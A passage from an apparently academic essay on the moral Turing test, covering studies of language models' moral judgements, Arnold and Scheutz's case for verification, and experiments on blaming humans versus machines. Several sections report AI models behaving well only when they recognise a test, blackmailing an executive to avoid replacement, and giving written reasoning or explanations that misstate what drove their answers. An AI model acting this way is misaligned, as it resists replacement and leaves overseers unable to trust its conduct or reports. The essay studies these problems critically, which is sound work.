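| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 2.20 |

When the sentence about the beard-cutter was changed so that he was only giving a shave, people's average rating rose from −2.9 to 0.5, while GPT-4o-mini's rating only rose from −3.9 to −3.8. When a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners was changed to one for "rightfully" convicted prisoners, people's ratings fell from 2.6 to −1.4, but GPT-4o-mini gave both campaigns almost the same high rating. It also gave a negative rating to someone who ran on the course during a marathon in order to win, apparently because the original sentence was about taking a shortcut.

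Some of the new sentences are bizarre. One, in which a person closes a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in, could be mistaken for a misprint, but the instructions told both people and models that surprising words were not errors. People's average ratings also vary less for the reworded actions than for the originals, which tends to lower a correlation. This smaller variation can't explain why a model would rate a shave almost as harshly as a deliberate humiliation.

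The high correlations on the original wording are also limited evidence, because a model can achieve them just by telling clearly good actions from clearly bad ones. People's average ratings of the 30 original actions were all either 2.4 and above or about −2 and below. Calculating from the published figures, a program that rated every action in the upper group +1 and every action in the lower group −1 would have a correlation of 0.99 with those averages. It would do as well as the best models in the table, even though it would rate a lie and a murder the same.

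Schröder and colleagues conclude that psychologists should not use language models as substitutes for human participants. Their results support that conclusion for the four models they tested, all now old. A current model may well distinguish "shave" from "shame", but someone would have to test that. The old 0.95 correlation isn't evidence about current models either.

### Different models, different verdicts

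Agreement with people also varies with the model. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put two classic dilemmas to the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1-mini, 1,000 times each. Asked whether to pull a lever to divert a trolley, GPT-4o answered yes 42 per cent of the time and o1-mini 99 per cent. Asked whether to push a man off a footbridge, which people are reluctant to do, GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini did so 40 per cent of the time.

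*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compared models with people on choices about whom a self-driving car should spare. Most of the GPT-4o family gave about as much weight as people did to the number of lives at stake. But they favoured pedestrians and the law-abiding much more strongly than people did, and gave less weight to age. A single score for overall resemblance would hide these differences and count them all against the models, including any that a thoughtful person might defend.

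Some faults can be found without comparing models to humans. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports research finding that language models answer "no" to moral dilemmas more often than "yes", even when rewording the question leaves the situation logically identical. If a model changes its advice because the question changes from "Should I stay?" to "Should I leave?", at least one of its answers is wrong by the model's own standards.

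### Good explanations and moral competence

These results don't show how well a model would handle a moral problem that nobody had set out for it. The one-sentence robbery question in the American trial included all the relevant facts, such as that the man wanted money for drugs and held someone at gunpoint, so GPT-4 only had to explain the case. Judges who liked the explanation were responding to both its reasoning and its style, and the trial did not measure how much each contributed.

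*Discerning What Matters* (2025) criticises earlier research for relying on scenarios of this kind and for checking verdicts instead of reasoning. It divides moral competence into five abilities: noticing which facts matter, deciding how much they matter, saying why, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when more information is needed. Its second experiment used new scenarios that mixed morally relevant facts with irrelevant detail. Several models were significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant facts, a reversal of the earlier pattern.

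That result helps explain how a model can write better moral explanations than a student and still be a poor choice for the care home's night shift. Suppose a caller asks for a resident's test results and mentions, during a long story about traffic, that the family has stopped speaking to him. A machine that missed this remark could still write a good paragraph on confidentiality if asked the next morning. From the published ratings, we could predict that readers would like the paragraph, but not whether the machine had read out the results.

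## Is resemblance to people the right bar for moral conduct?

Suppose the care home's machine never read out a result it shouldn't have, and judges could not tell its conduct from a good night worker's. In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that this would still be a poor basis for trusting it. They reject imitation as the basis of a moral test, even when judges compare actions instead of opinions. A machine could pass by deception or with inadequate reasoning. It could also pass while behaving worse than it is able to, which matters if people may demand more of machines than of one another.

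Arnold and Scheutz want designers to use verification instead, which means building a system so that people can check the reasoning behind its actions. Most of their case against the MTT is sound, but less of it depends on imitation than they suggest.

### Lying to pass

Requiring a machine to mislead the interrogator does little harm in a test of intelligence, because misleading a suspicious person takes some skill. In the MTT, however, a machine may have to lie to count as moral, for example by inventing a childhood, and if two machines have the same moral views, the one that lies better is more likely to pass.

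A defender of the test can reasonably reply that lying in the game, like bluffing in poker, wrongs nobody. Everyone has agreed to play, and the interrogator knows that one of the respondents is pretending. But if the rules permit lying, the organisers can't learn from the game whether the machine would lie to someone who had not agreed to play.

The philosopher Markus Pantsar asks why anyone should connect even intelligence with the ability to deceive. He proposes a test in which an AI joins a community of people and passes if, after enough interactions, they cannot identify it as a computer. He says this test isn't based on deception, but a member of the community could ask the AI whether it is a computer, and it would then have to lie, dodge the question or fail. Living among people for longer would give it more occasions to lie.

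The action version of the MTT avoids this difficulty, because the machine doesn't have to tell the judges anything about itself. It could be completely truthful with everyone it met. So the objection about lying to judges applies only to tests that use conversation.

### When does a moral test begin?

Arnold and Scheutz object that it is unclear when a moral test begins. An arithmetic exam has fixed start and end times, and nobody expects candidates to do arithmetic outside them. But if a machine lies while the organisers are explaining the rules, they could ignore the lie because the questions haven't started, or count it as part of the machine's moral record, as people normally would when judging whether someone is honest.

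A fixed starting time also gives a machine the chance to behave well only during the test. Suppose the care home's machine recognises a share *q* of the trial situations as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves at a rate *b* whenever it takes a situation to be real. Its rate of misbehaviour in the trial is

(1 − *q*) × *b*,

while its rate in ordinary use is *b*, provided that it never mistakes ordinary use for a test. If *q* is 90 per cent and *b* is 20 per cent, the home will see misbehaviour in 2 per cent of the trial situations and then in 20 per cent of the real ones. Running a longer trial of the same kind would only measure the misleading 2 per cent more precisely.

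Experiments that Anthropic published in 2025 give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Language models controlled a fictional company's email and could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 did so far more often when it had written that the situation seemed real than when it had written that it was probably a test. The experimenters did not randomly assign which of these the model wrote, so something else about the conversations may have affected both what it wrote and whether it resorted to blackmail. Still, an organiser who saw only the conversations in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested would have judged it too favourably.

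Human workers also behave better when a supervisor is watching. The home can make unannounced checks on both the workers and the machine, and keep a record of everything the machine does after the trial. These measures would reduce the problem, but the home would then discover the machine's faults through its mistakes with real residents.

### The reasons behind an answer

Judges in an MTT see what a machine says or does, but not the reasoning behind it. Arnold and Scheutz think this lets a machine with inadequate reasoning pass. Suppose that in the home's trial every stranger who calls for a test result sounds agitated, while every relative with permission to hear one sounds calm. One machine checks the resident's list of permitted callers, and another refuses anyone who sounds agitated. Throughout the trial, both give the same answers as a careful night worker. But the second machine will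 later read out a result to a calm stranger and turn away a frightened daughter whose name is on the list.

Test cases with calm strangers and agitated daughters would expose this fault, but the organisers would have to think of the distinction first, and a machine might rely on something that no one had thought of. Interrogators could also ask the machine for its reasons, but it could recite the home's policy on permitted callers even if it had never consulted the list.

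Human reasons are hidden as well, so Gerdes and Øhrstrøm thought it reasonable to judge both people and robots by their performance. Arnold and Scheutz disagree with them mainly on this point. A care home can't look inside a night worker's mind to see why she refused a call, but engineers can design a machine to record its reasoning. A test that relies on outward behaviour leaves out evidence that a designer could have supplied.

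### Saying and doing

Arnold and Scheutz also object to the gap between giving moral reasons and acting on them. Thomas and Hussain cite this objection to support their own complaint that the MTT doesn't test moral action.

In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, some models wrote that blackmail would be unethical and then sent the threatening message anyway. A judge who had only asked these models for their opinion of blackmail might have given them full marks.

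Estrada notes that Arnold and Scheutz also reject a "Total" MTT, which covers the full range of moral behaviour instead of conversation alone. This follows from their other objections, since a machine can do the right thing for a bad reason or only while someone is watching. So the gap between words and deeds is a good objection to the original MTT, and to the trials in which language models explained why robbery was wrong, but it is not their main reason for rejecting moral Turing tests altogether.

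### Can a long pretence become the real thing?

Critics of Turing's original test objected that a machine might imitate thinking without thinking. Arnold and Scheutz consider this objection stronger against the moral version, because a machine that pretends to think for long enough may actually be thinking, while one that keeps pretending to be moral may still not be moral.

Arithmetic shows why pretending to think is difficult. Someone who pretends to add long columns of figures but gets every total right is really adding, unless someone else is giving him the answers. There is at least a plausible argument that, similarly, nobody could fake intelligent answers to an unlimited range of new questions without some intelligence. Conversation is less clear-cut than arithmetic, though, and some philosophers would deny that even a perfect conversationalist must understand what it says.

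Pretending to be kind can show cleverness and patience, but it does not make someone kind. A nephew who wants his aunt's money may visit her every Sunday for ten years, and his visits may be indistinguishable from those of a nephew who loves her. In a passage that Estrada quotes, Arnold and Scheutz say that the Moral Turing Test's "imitative premise sets up an unbridgeable gulf between its method and its goal".

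"Unbridgeable" seems too strong. We call the nephew's kindness a pretence because we think he would stop visiting if his aunt cut him out of her will. If she does and he keeps visiting, we have evidence that he cares about her after all. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things, so the nephew might even have started out pretending and grown fond of her.

A test could therefore better distinguish real from pretended morality by varying what a machine stands to gain and whether it has evidence that anyone is watching. Organisers could never try every circumstance, and some philosophers think a moral act needs a conscious motive, which varied behaviour would not establish. For someone who only wants to know whether the machine will keep treating residents well, the distinction matters mostly because pretended morality tends not to last.

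### What verification inspects

Arnold and Scheutz describe verification as the design of transparent, accountable reasoning processes that reliably show in advance what a system will do. On their laboratory's page about the paper, they add that the system should explicitly represent decisions based on norms, which are rules about what an agent must, may or must not do. The inspector looks at the norms in the system, how it applies them to a situation, and whether its actions follow from the result.

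In the care home, the designers might begin with the norm that the machine may disclose a test result only to a caller who is on the resident's list and has confirmed their identity. For every situation *s* that the system can represent, they would want it to be true that

disclose(*s*) → listed(*s*) ∧ confirmed(*s*).

The arrow means "only if", and ∧ means "and". A trial with 100 calls checks the formula in 100 situations. If the program is simple enough, its designers can instead prove that it discloses information only after both checks pass, which covers every situation the system can represent. They would also have the program record which norm it applied to each call, so that they could find out whether a mistake came from a wrong norm, an outdated list or a misheard name.

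Verification would catch the machine that listens for agitation, because agitation isn't in the formula. It would also deal with the problem of when the test begins, since a proof about the program holds whether or not anyone is watching. Arnold and Scheutz therefore have good reason to prefer verification where designers can carry it out.

A proof covers the system's representation of a situation, though, and the representation may be wrong. If an impostor can imitate the daughter's voice, the machine will record the daughter's identity as confirmed and disclose the result without violating its norm. The norm may also be bad. A paramedic who urgently needs to know what drugs a resident has taken won't be on the list, and a machine that refuses to tell her will pass verification.

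Designers who write norms into a machine also have to choose those norms, which means settling at least some disagreements about morality. Allen, Varner and Zinser designed the MTT so that followers of Kant and Bentham could use the same test without agreeing on a moral theory. Verification lets other people see what the designers decided and object to it, but it doesn't establish who is right.

### Can anyone verify a language model?

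Arnold and Scheutz published their proposal in 2016, before large language models came into wide use. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that its developers adjust during training, and the model contains no list of norms that an inspector can read. The developers may write down principles and train the model to follow them, but those principles describe what the developers wanted, and the model may have learned something else.

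Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this does not always provide the transparency that Arnold and Scheutz asked for. Researchers have tested this by slipping a hint about the answer into a question. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, models often switched to the hinted answer, but more often than not their written reasoning didn't mention the hint. In those cases, an inspector who read the reasoning would have been misled about why the model chose its answer.

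A model's later explanations can be wrong too. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers traced the internal computation a model used to add two-digit numbers. It estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one. The total was right, so the false explanation did no harm. If a model explained a decision about a resident's medicine in the same way, the home would be checking a method the model had not used.

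Written reasoning is still useful despite these results. If a model writes down a plan to blackmail someone, for example, its developers are warned. But when the text contains no bad reason, that is only weak evidence that no bad reason influenced the model. Tracing the computation itself is closer to what Arnold and Scheutz had in mind, and researchers can now do it for parts of some models' behaviour. Identifying everything that leads a large model to act as it does is far harder, and nobody appears to have done it.

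Designers can verify something more limited. They can put an ordinary program between the model and the residents' records that releases a result only when its own checks on the caller succeed. They could then prove that the formula holds for this program without understanding the model. The home would then have good reason to think that the machine will not disclose a result to an unlisted caller. But it would learn nothing new about how the model treats a frightened resident who wants company, and no one can write such a neat formula for that.

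### Bohn's defence and Proudfoot's reply

The fullest recent defence of the MTT is philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn's *The Moral Turing Test: a defense* (2024). It asks whether an AI can act morally and defends the MTT as a "good sufficiency test" of whether it does. If the test is sufficient, a machine that passes acts morally, but one that fails might too.

Bohn's claim covers only machines that pass the test, so it isn't refuted by a machine that fails because it returns every lost wallet and judges recognise it. He also claims only that a machine that passes acts morally, whereas *When is any agent a moral agent?* requires a moral agent to be answerable for its actions too.

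Antipov interprets Bohn as treating moral action much as Turing treated thinking. The test lets people point to something and say that it acts morally, without first defining morality. Antipov also says that acting morally, on this view, requires enough autonomy to choose an action that counts as moral. A reconstruction of the argument from this account has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent acts morally if it has enough autonomy to choose what to do and chooses actions that count as moral.
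2. A machine that passes a well-run MTT has that autonomy and makes such choices.
3. Therefore, a machine that passes a well-run MTT acts morally.

Anyone who thinks that moral action also requires understanding or a conscious motive will reject the first premise. Antipov describes Bohn's position as behaviourist and contrasts it with the view that a machine without understanding cannot fully act morally, however well it behaves.

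Bohn doesn't think that imitating consciousness is enough to produce it. In *Skeptical about conscious machines*, from the University of Agder, he compares artificial consciousness to a great actor playing Hamlet, who "doesn't become Hamlet". To keep both views, he presumably has to hold that a machine can act morally without being conscious. That position is coherent. An actor who plays a philanthropist doesn't become one, but if he gives away real money during the play, the people who receive it are better off.

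Diane Proudfoot replied to Bohn later in 2024 in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test*. According to Antipov, she argued that the MTT is vulnerable to false positives, because a machine may pass if its programmer is cunning or its judge is credulous. This is an objection to the second premise. It overlaps with Arnold and Scheutz's worry about deception, although here the deceiver may be the programmer rather than the machine.

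False positives matter a great deal for a sufficiency test. Suppose that 100 machines out of 1,000 act morally, and that 90 of them pass. If one in ten of the other 900 also passes, that adds another 90, so only half of the machines that pass act morally. For that share to reach 95 per cent, no more than about one in 200 of the others could pass. A test can therefore be a bad sufficiency test even if moral machines nearly always pass it. The number of false positives will probably rise once developers know what the judges look for, because they can train machines to supply it.

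On Proudfoot's interpretation of Turing, whether a computer thinks depends partly on how an average interrogator responds to it. A similar theory of morality would not help Bohn much. Some philosophers think an act is wrong because of the disapproval it would arouse, but they usually mean the disapproval of a judge who knows the relevant facts, and a judge whom the programmer has fooled does not know them.

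Bohn (2025) replied to Proudfoot in the three-page *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test*. According to Antipov, Bohn claims that the test detects artificial morality, not natural morality. In a note, Antipov describes artificial morality as human morality reduced to machine-readable code by turning moral rules and principles into a formal system.

The distinction leaves most of Proudfoot's objection unanswered. It does deal with a programmer who makes a machine behave well everywhere, by whatever trick, because that machine has artificial morality and should pass. But a programmer may instead make the machine behave well only in the situations that judges are likely to choose. It then lacks even artificial morality, and judges who pass it are mistaken. The distinction also does not help with credulous judges, who may be wrong about the behaviour itself.

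Bohn's answer also changes what a pass would mean. *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* describes how research in AI and cognitive science has encouraged people to interpret "thinking" as a kind of computation. The meaning of "acting morally" could change in the same way, until it covers anything that follows formalised rules. Bohn would then be right that a machine can act morally, but people who had doubted it would not have been wrong in the sense they meant.

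### Alignment without moral agency

Arnold and Scheutz reject the MTT partly because imitation can't establish moral agency. Estrada replies that a machine could conform to human values, or conflict with them, without being a moral agent. His example is the paperclip maximiser, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that makes paperclips regardless of the harm to people. It would be dangerous even if it were a pure automaton. Estrada says the MTT may still be useful if people only want to align their machines.

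He is right that the two aims differ, and this removes one of the objections. The care home doesn't need to know whether its machine has a conscience. If a machine with no inner life kept every confidence and called a nurse whenever a resident fell, the home would have what it wanted.

The other objections become more serious, if anything. A machine that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested is a standard example of bad alignment. Hidden reasoning also matters, because a machine that listens for agitation instead of checking the list will eventually disclose something it shouldn't. Even someone who cares only about results has to predict them, and Arnold and Scheutz's objections about deception and reasoning are reasons to doubt that the MTT can predict them.

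Estrada also moves quickly from values to behaviour. He first defines value alignment as conformity to human values. He then calls a machine behaviourally aligned if it behaves indistinguishably from a human, and treats value alignment as the special case that concerns moral behaviour. But people often fail to act on their values. Most people think they should return a lost wallet, yet some of them keep the wallets they find. A machine that kept wallets as often as people do would match human behaviour and could pass an identification test, but it would ignore the value that people hold.

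Estrada finds it awkward that Arnold and Scheutz reject the MTT and yet, in a 2017 paper with Daniel Kasenberg, work on value alignment without connecting the two subjects. The subjects are connected, because in both cases they think that behaviour leaves out too much and want designers to represent norms explicitly. In 2016, Arnold and Scheutz doubted that judges could learn whether a machine is moral by observing what it does. In the 2017 paper, they and Kasenberg doubt that a machine can learn what people value just by observing what people do, because ethical judgement also involves norms and what would have happened otherwise.

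Antipov concludes that the MTT can demonstrate that an artificial system is ethically safe but can't prove that it is a moral agent in the human sense. He thinks the test could be useful for checking devices made for particular circumstances, such as PARO, a social robot used in the care of elderly people. His conclusion about moral agency is convincing, but the one about safety is more doubtful. A safety test has to predict how a machine will behave after the test, and the MTT does this badly if the machine can recognise that it is being tested. The safety claim is most plausible for devices such as PARO, which can do so little that the judges could observe most of it.

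### What the fair-play reading changes

Estrada says that his fair-play test does not depend on imitation. If the home judged the machine by its written rules for staff, the machine could tell every resident that it was a machine without lowering its score. It would have no reason to invent a childhood or to keep a few wallets to avoid suspicion. The objection that imitation rewards lying about one's nature therefore doesn't apply to the fair-play reading.

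A machine could still deceive the home about its conduct. Job applicants exaggerate their patience at interviews, and new staff are on their best behaviour in the first week. The fair-play machine has the same incentive to behave well until it has the job, and the formula for a machine that recognises tests applies to it unchanged. Employers have some protection against this, such as references from earlier jobs and a probationary period. If the home uses these for its staff, under the fair-play reading it must also use them for the machine, and they would be an improvement on a single trial. A reference would be less informative if the developers had updated the machine since its last job.

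Hidden reasoning is harder to deal with, because reasons are part of the standard that people apply to one another. They judge a nurse who gives the wrong dose on purpose differently from one who does it by accident, and they think less of the nephew once they learn about the will. A fair-play test of moral conduct must therefore consider why the machine acted, except where the existing standard covers only results. People usually learn someone's reasons by asking, but a language model's answer may have little to do with what produced its behaviour.

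People's explanations aren't entirely reliable either. In the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. If the home believes its staff's explanations but dismisses all of the machine's, it needs evidence that the machine's are less reliable. The experiments with hints are a start, but a proper comparison would require putting people through the same procedure.

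The gap between words and deeds closes only if the organisers copy a practice that also assesses deeds. A machine that passed a nursing student's written paper on confidentiality would have met the same standard as the student on that paper. But no hospital lets a student work unsupervised just because she passed it. She also has to look after patients while an experienced nurse watches. An organiser who declared the machine fit for the ward after only the written paper would have left out the harder half of the practice.

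## Should machines and people answer to the same moral standards?

Psychologists have tested whether people practise fair play when they judge a machine's moral conduct. They give two groups the same story, with a person as the agent in one version and a machine in the other. The groups often judge the agents differently, for several reasons. Readers may think a machine ought to do something a person need not, which is a difference in norms. They may expect the same of both agents but blame one more for falling short. They may trust the same advice less when it comes from a machine.

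### One life for four

Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) reported the first comparison of this sort in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*. Across two online experiments, 316 participants read about a repairman or a repair robot who could either let a runaway train kill four people or divert it towards one. Participants more strongly expected the robot than the man to divert the train, and blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They generally thought the man was permitted to divert the train, but blamed him more for doing so than for doing nothing.

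Participants blamed the reluctant robot more than the man, but they may have judged both by the same rule, which is to blame whoever fails to do what they should. If they thought the robot had a duty to act and the man did not, only the robot failed in its duty. The extra blame therefore does not show that they were harsher on robots.

Later results complicate this explanation. According to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023), Takanori Komatsu found that neither the kind of agent nor its choice affected how wrong people thought the choice was. But when Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared Americans and Japanese in 2021, people again blamed robots more than humans for not making the sacrifice. If both results are right, a difference in norms can't fully explain the extra blame.

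The 2023 paper also reports three new experiments with 626 participants. When the agent could divert a trolley, participants judged an AI more immoral and more blameworthy than a human, whichever choice it made. When the agent could push someone off a footbridge, their judgements depended on the choice but not on whether the agent was an AI or a human.

People don't simply expect robots to save the most lives, either. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes a rescue in which the agent must save either one innocent victim or two people who caused the accident. In eight experiments with 3,752 participants, people judged a robot more favourably for saving the innocent victim, and the same pattern appeared in a web survey of about 19,000 people. Unlike in the train story, the robot could not choose to do nothing and had to decide whom to save. Participants may therefore have wanted it to consider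 guilt as well as numbers.

*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes another study by Malle and colleagues, in which the agent had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist target and risk killing a child. People blamed a human pilot much more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. They may have been judging the pilot partly by his role, since cancelling a strike could mean disobeying an order, and people may think that a soldier's duty to obey doesn't apply to a drone.

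Small changes in wording also affect such results. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* reports an experiment in which people held a human more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. The experimenters then removed phrases about what the agents knew or cared about and clarified the question about responsibility. The pattern reversed, and participants gave both humans and robots more praise for good consequences than blame for bad ones. Writing that a robot "didn't care" tells readers something about its mind, and they may interpret the phrase differently than they would for a person.

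### Blame when both drivers fail

Traffic accidents are a better test of whether people blame humans and machines unequally, because everyone agrees that a driver should avoid a pedestrian. Awad et al. (2020) ran five studies of fatal crashes involving cars with two drivers, a main driver who steered and a standby driver who watched for mistakes. The main driver was the human in some versions and the machine in others. Participants rated the blame due to the human and to either the car or its manufacturer from 0 to 100, and the researchers pooled the car and manufacturer ratings as blame for the machine.

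When only the standby driver made a mistake, by steering a car that was on a safe course into a pedestrian, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. But when the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to intervene, participants in the first two studies rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine for blame and for causing the death.

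Participants were generally willing to blame machines. In the second study, a fully automated car received a blame score of 75.6 when it killed a pedestrian. When a machine made the same mistake in a car it shared with a human, it scored 59.5 as the main driver and 48.5 as the standby driver. The human's presence seems to have reduced the blame people gave the machine.

The gap was much smaller in the largest study, in which Awad and colleagues showed realistic newspaper stories to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The human's rating was only 2.6 points higher, compared with nearly 11 points in an earlier study with similar stories and 375 online workers. The researchers warn that when both drivers make mistakes, juries may excuse manufacturers, who would then have too little reason to improve their cars. A gap of two or three points out of 100 is weak support for that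 warning, although jurors would hear far more about a crash than these participants did.

Other crash studies have produced conflicting results. *Low-rank human-like agents* cites one in which people held an automated vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally serious accident. In another, people judged the automated vehicle's crash more harshly and thought its victims deserved more compensation.

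Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such difference. In their first two studies, people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, and the size of this effect did not depend on whether the agent was human or machine. In the third study, blaming one agent reduced the blame for the other, regardless of which was the machine. They conclude that people hold machines to human standards when they see them as autonomous. That could explain why some experimenters find a gap and others don't, but to test it, experimenters would have to vary how autonomous the machine seems while keeping its conduct the same.

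The broadest evidence is a review by Zhou (2025) of 162 studies that compared people's responses to artificial agents and to humans in matched interactions. On average, people attributed less agency and responsibility to the artificial agents and were less morally engaged with them. An average over so many tasks can't predict how a jury will judge a particular crash, but it makes it unlikely that people usually treat artificial agents and humans alike.

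### Character and competence

People also judge an agent's character. In *Artificial virtue* (2020), Gamez, Shank and colleagues gave participants descriptions of humans or AIs behaving virtuously or viciously in matters of truth, justice, fear, wealth and honour. Participants attributed both virtue and vice to the AIs, but less strongly than to the humans.

These participants attributed less virtue and less vice to AIs than to people, perhaps because they thought the behaviour revealed less about an AI's character. A consistently harsh judge would have attributed less virtue but more vice to AIs. A person who returns a wallet has probably resisted a temptation to keep it, while a machine that does so may have had no use for the money. Both did the right thing, but only the person's action is much evidence of honesty. The participants may therefore have applied the same standard of virtue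 to both and found less evidence that the AIs met it.

Competence raises a similar question in medicine. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reported eight experiments with 5,837 participants. In the first, 628 people read about a man who had been in a coma for five years and would probably never wake. A human or robot doctor either turned off his life support or kept it on. On a seven-point scale, participants approved of turning it off 0.76 points more when the doctor was human. Their approval of keeping it on didn't depend on whether the doctor was human or a robot. A Czech sample of 301 people showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.52 points.

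In another experiment the patient was conscious, in distress and asking for help to die. Laakasuo and colleagues say in the abstract that the preference for human doctors disappeared for active euthanasia, which includes a lethal injection. But their detailed results show a significant preference for the human when the doctor sedated the patient to death. The only non-significant difference was for withdrawing treatment at the patient's request, where the estimate was 0.29 points in the human's favour (95 per cent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.70), so the preference there may have been smaller or unchanged.

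The last two experiments are more useful for deciding whether this is a double standard. Approval of the AI was lower partly because people doubted its competence and its ability to explain its decisions. A patient's family would have similar doubts about a human doctor who was less competent or refused to explain herself. If people distrust the AI only because they think it makes more mistakes, they are holding it to the same standard as a human doctor, and evidence that it makes fewer should change their minds. If they still object after seeing that evidence, they need another reason.

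One possible reason is that people don't want machines to make such decisions at all. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), found this aversion in driving, law, medicine and war, and found that it arose partly because people thought machines lacked a complete mind. Someone can admire a robot's decision and still think, without contradiction, that a person should have made it, just as a voter can agree with a policy but object that an unelected official introduced it.

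### The same advice from two advisers

Laakasuo and colleagues also varied whether a human or a machine recommended turning off the life support before another human or machine made the final decision. In an experiment with 1,154 participants, approval of turning it off was highest when humans both recommended and decided, and lowest when machines did both. When the decision was to keep the patient alive, approval did not depend on which of them recommended or decided. Participants rated the decision rather than the advice, so lower approval is only indirect evidence that they trusted the machine's recommendation less.

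Garcia and colleagues found that judges agreed less with moral answers they attributed to machines, but the judges had to guess which answers came from machines. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl gave people advice about a trolley dilemma, which they said came from either ChatGPT or a human moral adviser. The advice influenced people's judgements about as much in either case. People may therefore follow a machine's advice even if they say they would rather not ask for it.

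A robot adviser also has to decide whether its advice should follow the norms people apply to robots or those they apply to humans. *I Need Your Advice…* (2021) gives the example of a robot advising a human co-worker in the trolley problem. If people blame a human less for doing nothing but expect a robot to act, it seems better for the robot to advise inaction, or at least to explain the difference, because the co-worker will take the blame. But if we think that four lives outweigh one, it is hard to see why the right advice should depend on whether a human or a robot pulls the lever.

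### Reasons to demand more of a machine

The experiments show that people sometimes use different standards for machines and people, but not that they should. Arnold and Scheutz point out that people may demand more of machines than of one another. This is also a problem for the fair-play reading, because it implies that the human standard may be the wrong one for a machine.

One reason to demand more of a machine is that it may be able to do more. Suppose two residents of the care home fall at the same moment in different rooms. Nobody would blame the night worker for reaching the second one late. A machine with a camera in every room could have called another nurse immediately, and we would expect it to. We would still be holding both to the same standard, which is to do what they reasonably can for a resident who needs help. If we gave the night worker the same cameras and an alarm button,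 we would expect more of her too.

Being less capable excuses a machine less than it excuses a person. In 1971, the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, so her injured passenger's claim did not depend on how hard she had tried. Similarly, if a machine can't tell a frightened resident from a sleepy one, the home that chose to use it should not let it decide whom to check on.

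Another reason to hold machines to stricter standards is that many of them can run copies of the same software. If 10,000 drivers each meet the same rare hazard once a year, with a one in 1,000 chance of crashing, and their mistakes are independent, we should expect about ten crashes. If all 10,000 cars instead run the same software, with a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a fault that makes every car crash, the expected number is still ten, but either every car will crash or none will. A regulator who approves bad software may therefore put 10,000 dangerous cars on the road, compared with one dangerous driver when an examiner passes someone who should have failed.

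This is a good reason to demand more evidence before approving the software, and to require a quick way of taking every copy off the road. It less clearly justifies a lower permitted accident rate, because one update can also correct a fault in every car, while a driver who learns from a near miss teaches almost nobody else. A lower rate would make sense if 10,000 crashes at once did more damage than the same number spread over many years, for example because hospitals could not treat all the injured.

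Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, note that philosophers consider it patently absurd to blame robots, but that people in experiments sometimes do so anyway. Punishment may not work on a robot, which has no money to compensate a victim and, as far as anyone knows, no fear of prison. If punishment can't deter it, people have more reason to make sure in advance that it will behave well.

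But the owner or manufacturer can pay, and usually has more money than a night worker. Courts can fine a company, and regulators can withdraw its product. So the fact that robots can't be punished mainly shows that the law must specify in advance who is responsible. If victims' families are left with nobody they can properly blame, that fact also gives some additional support to a stricter performance standard, because a safer machine would put fewer families in that position.

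### Reasons to demand the same

The simplest argument for equal standards is that the victim suffers the same harm whether a person or a machine causes it. If we accept a certain risk from human drivers but forbid a self-driving car that imposes a smaller one, we protect pedestrians less than we could. A regulator can easily overlook the people killed by human drivers while a safer car waits for approval, because nobody knows which of them it would have saved.

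In a hypothetical country, people drive 10 billion miles a year and kill 100 people, or ten per billion miles. Sober, attentive drivers kill seven per billion miles, but drunk drivers and people looking at their phones raise the average. A company has a self-driving car that would kill six per billion miles and replace half of all driving as soon as the regulator approved it.

If the regulator asks the machine to match sober, attentive drivers, it passes immediately, and machines will kill 30 people a year instead of the 50 that human drivers would have killed. If the regulator instead demands no more than two deaths per billion miles, the company needs five years to improve the car, after which machines will kill ten people a year instead of 30. The table is based on the assumption that the company will improve its car only if the regulator makes it do so, which is unfavourable to equal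 standards.

| Rule for machines | Deaths in years 1–5 | Deaths in years 6–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not allowed | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| No worse than sober drivers | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| At most two deaths per billion miles | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Sober-driver rule for five years, then the stricter rule | 400 | 300 | 700 |

The equal and strict rules lead to the same number of deaths over ten years. After that, the strict rule saves another 20 people a year. But the regulator could instead approve the car now and announce that the limit will fall in year six. This saves 100 more lives than making the company wait, provided that the company can still improve the car on time. The calculation therefore supports setting high standards for machines, but not keeping a safer machine off the road until it meets them.

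In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made a far more detailed comparison. They found that introducing self-driving cars when they were only somewhat safer than people usually saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. Awad and colleagues make a related point about legal liability. If manufacturers don't know how much they will have to pay after a crash, they will charge more for automated cars. Fewer people will then buy them, and human drivers will continue to cause fatal crashes.

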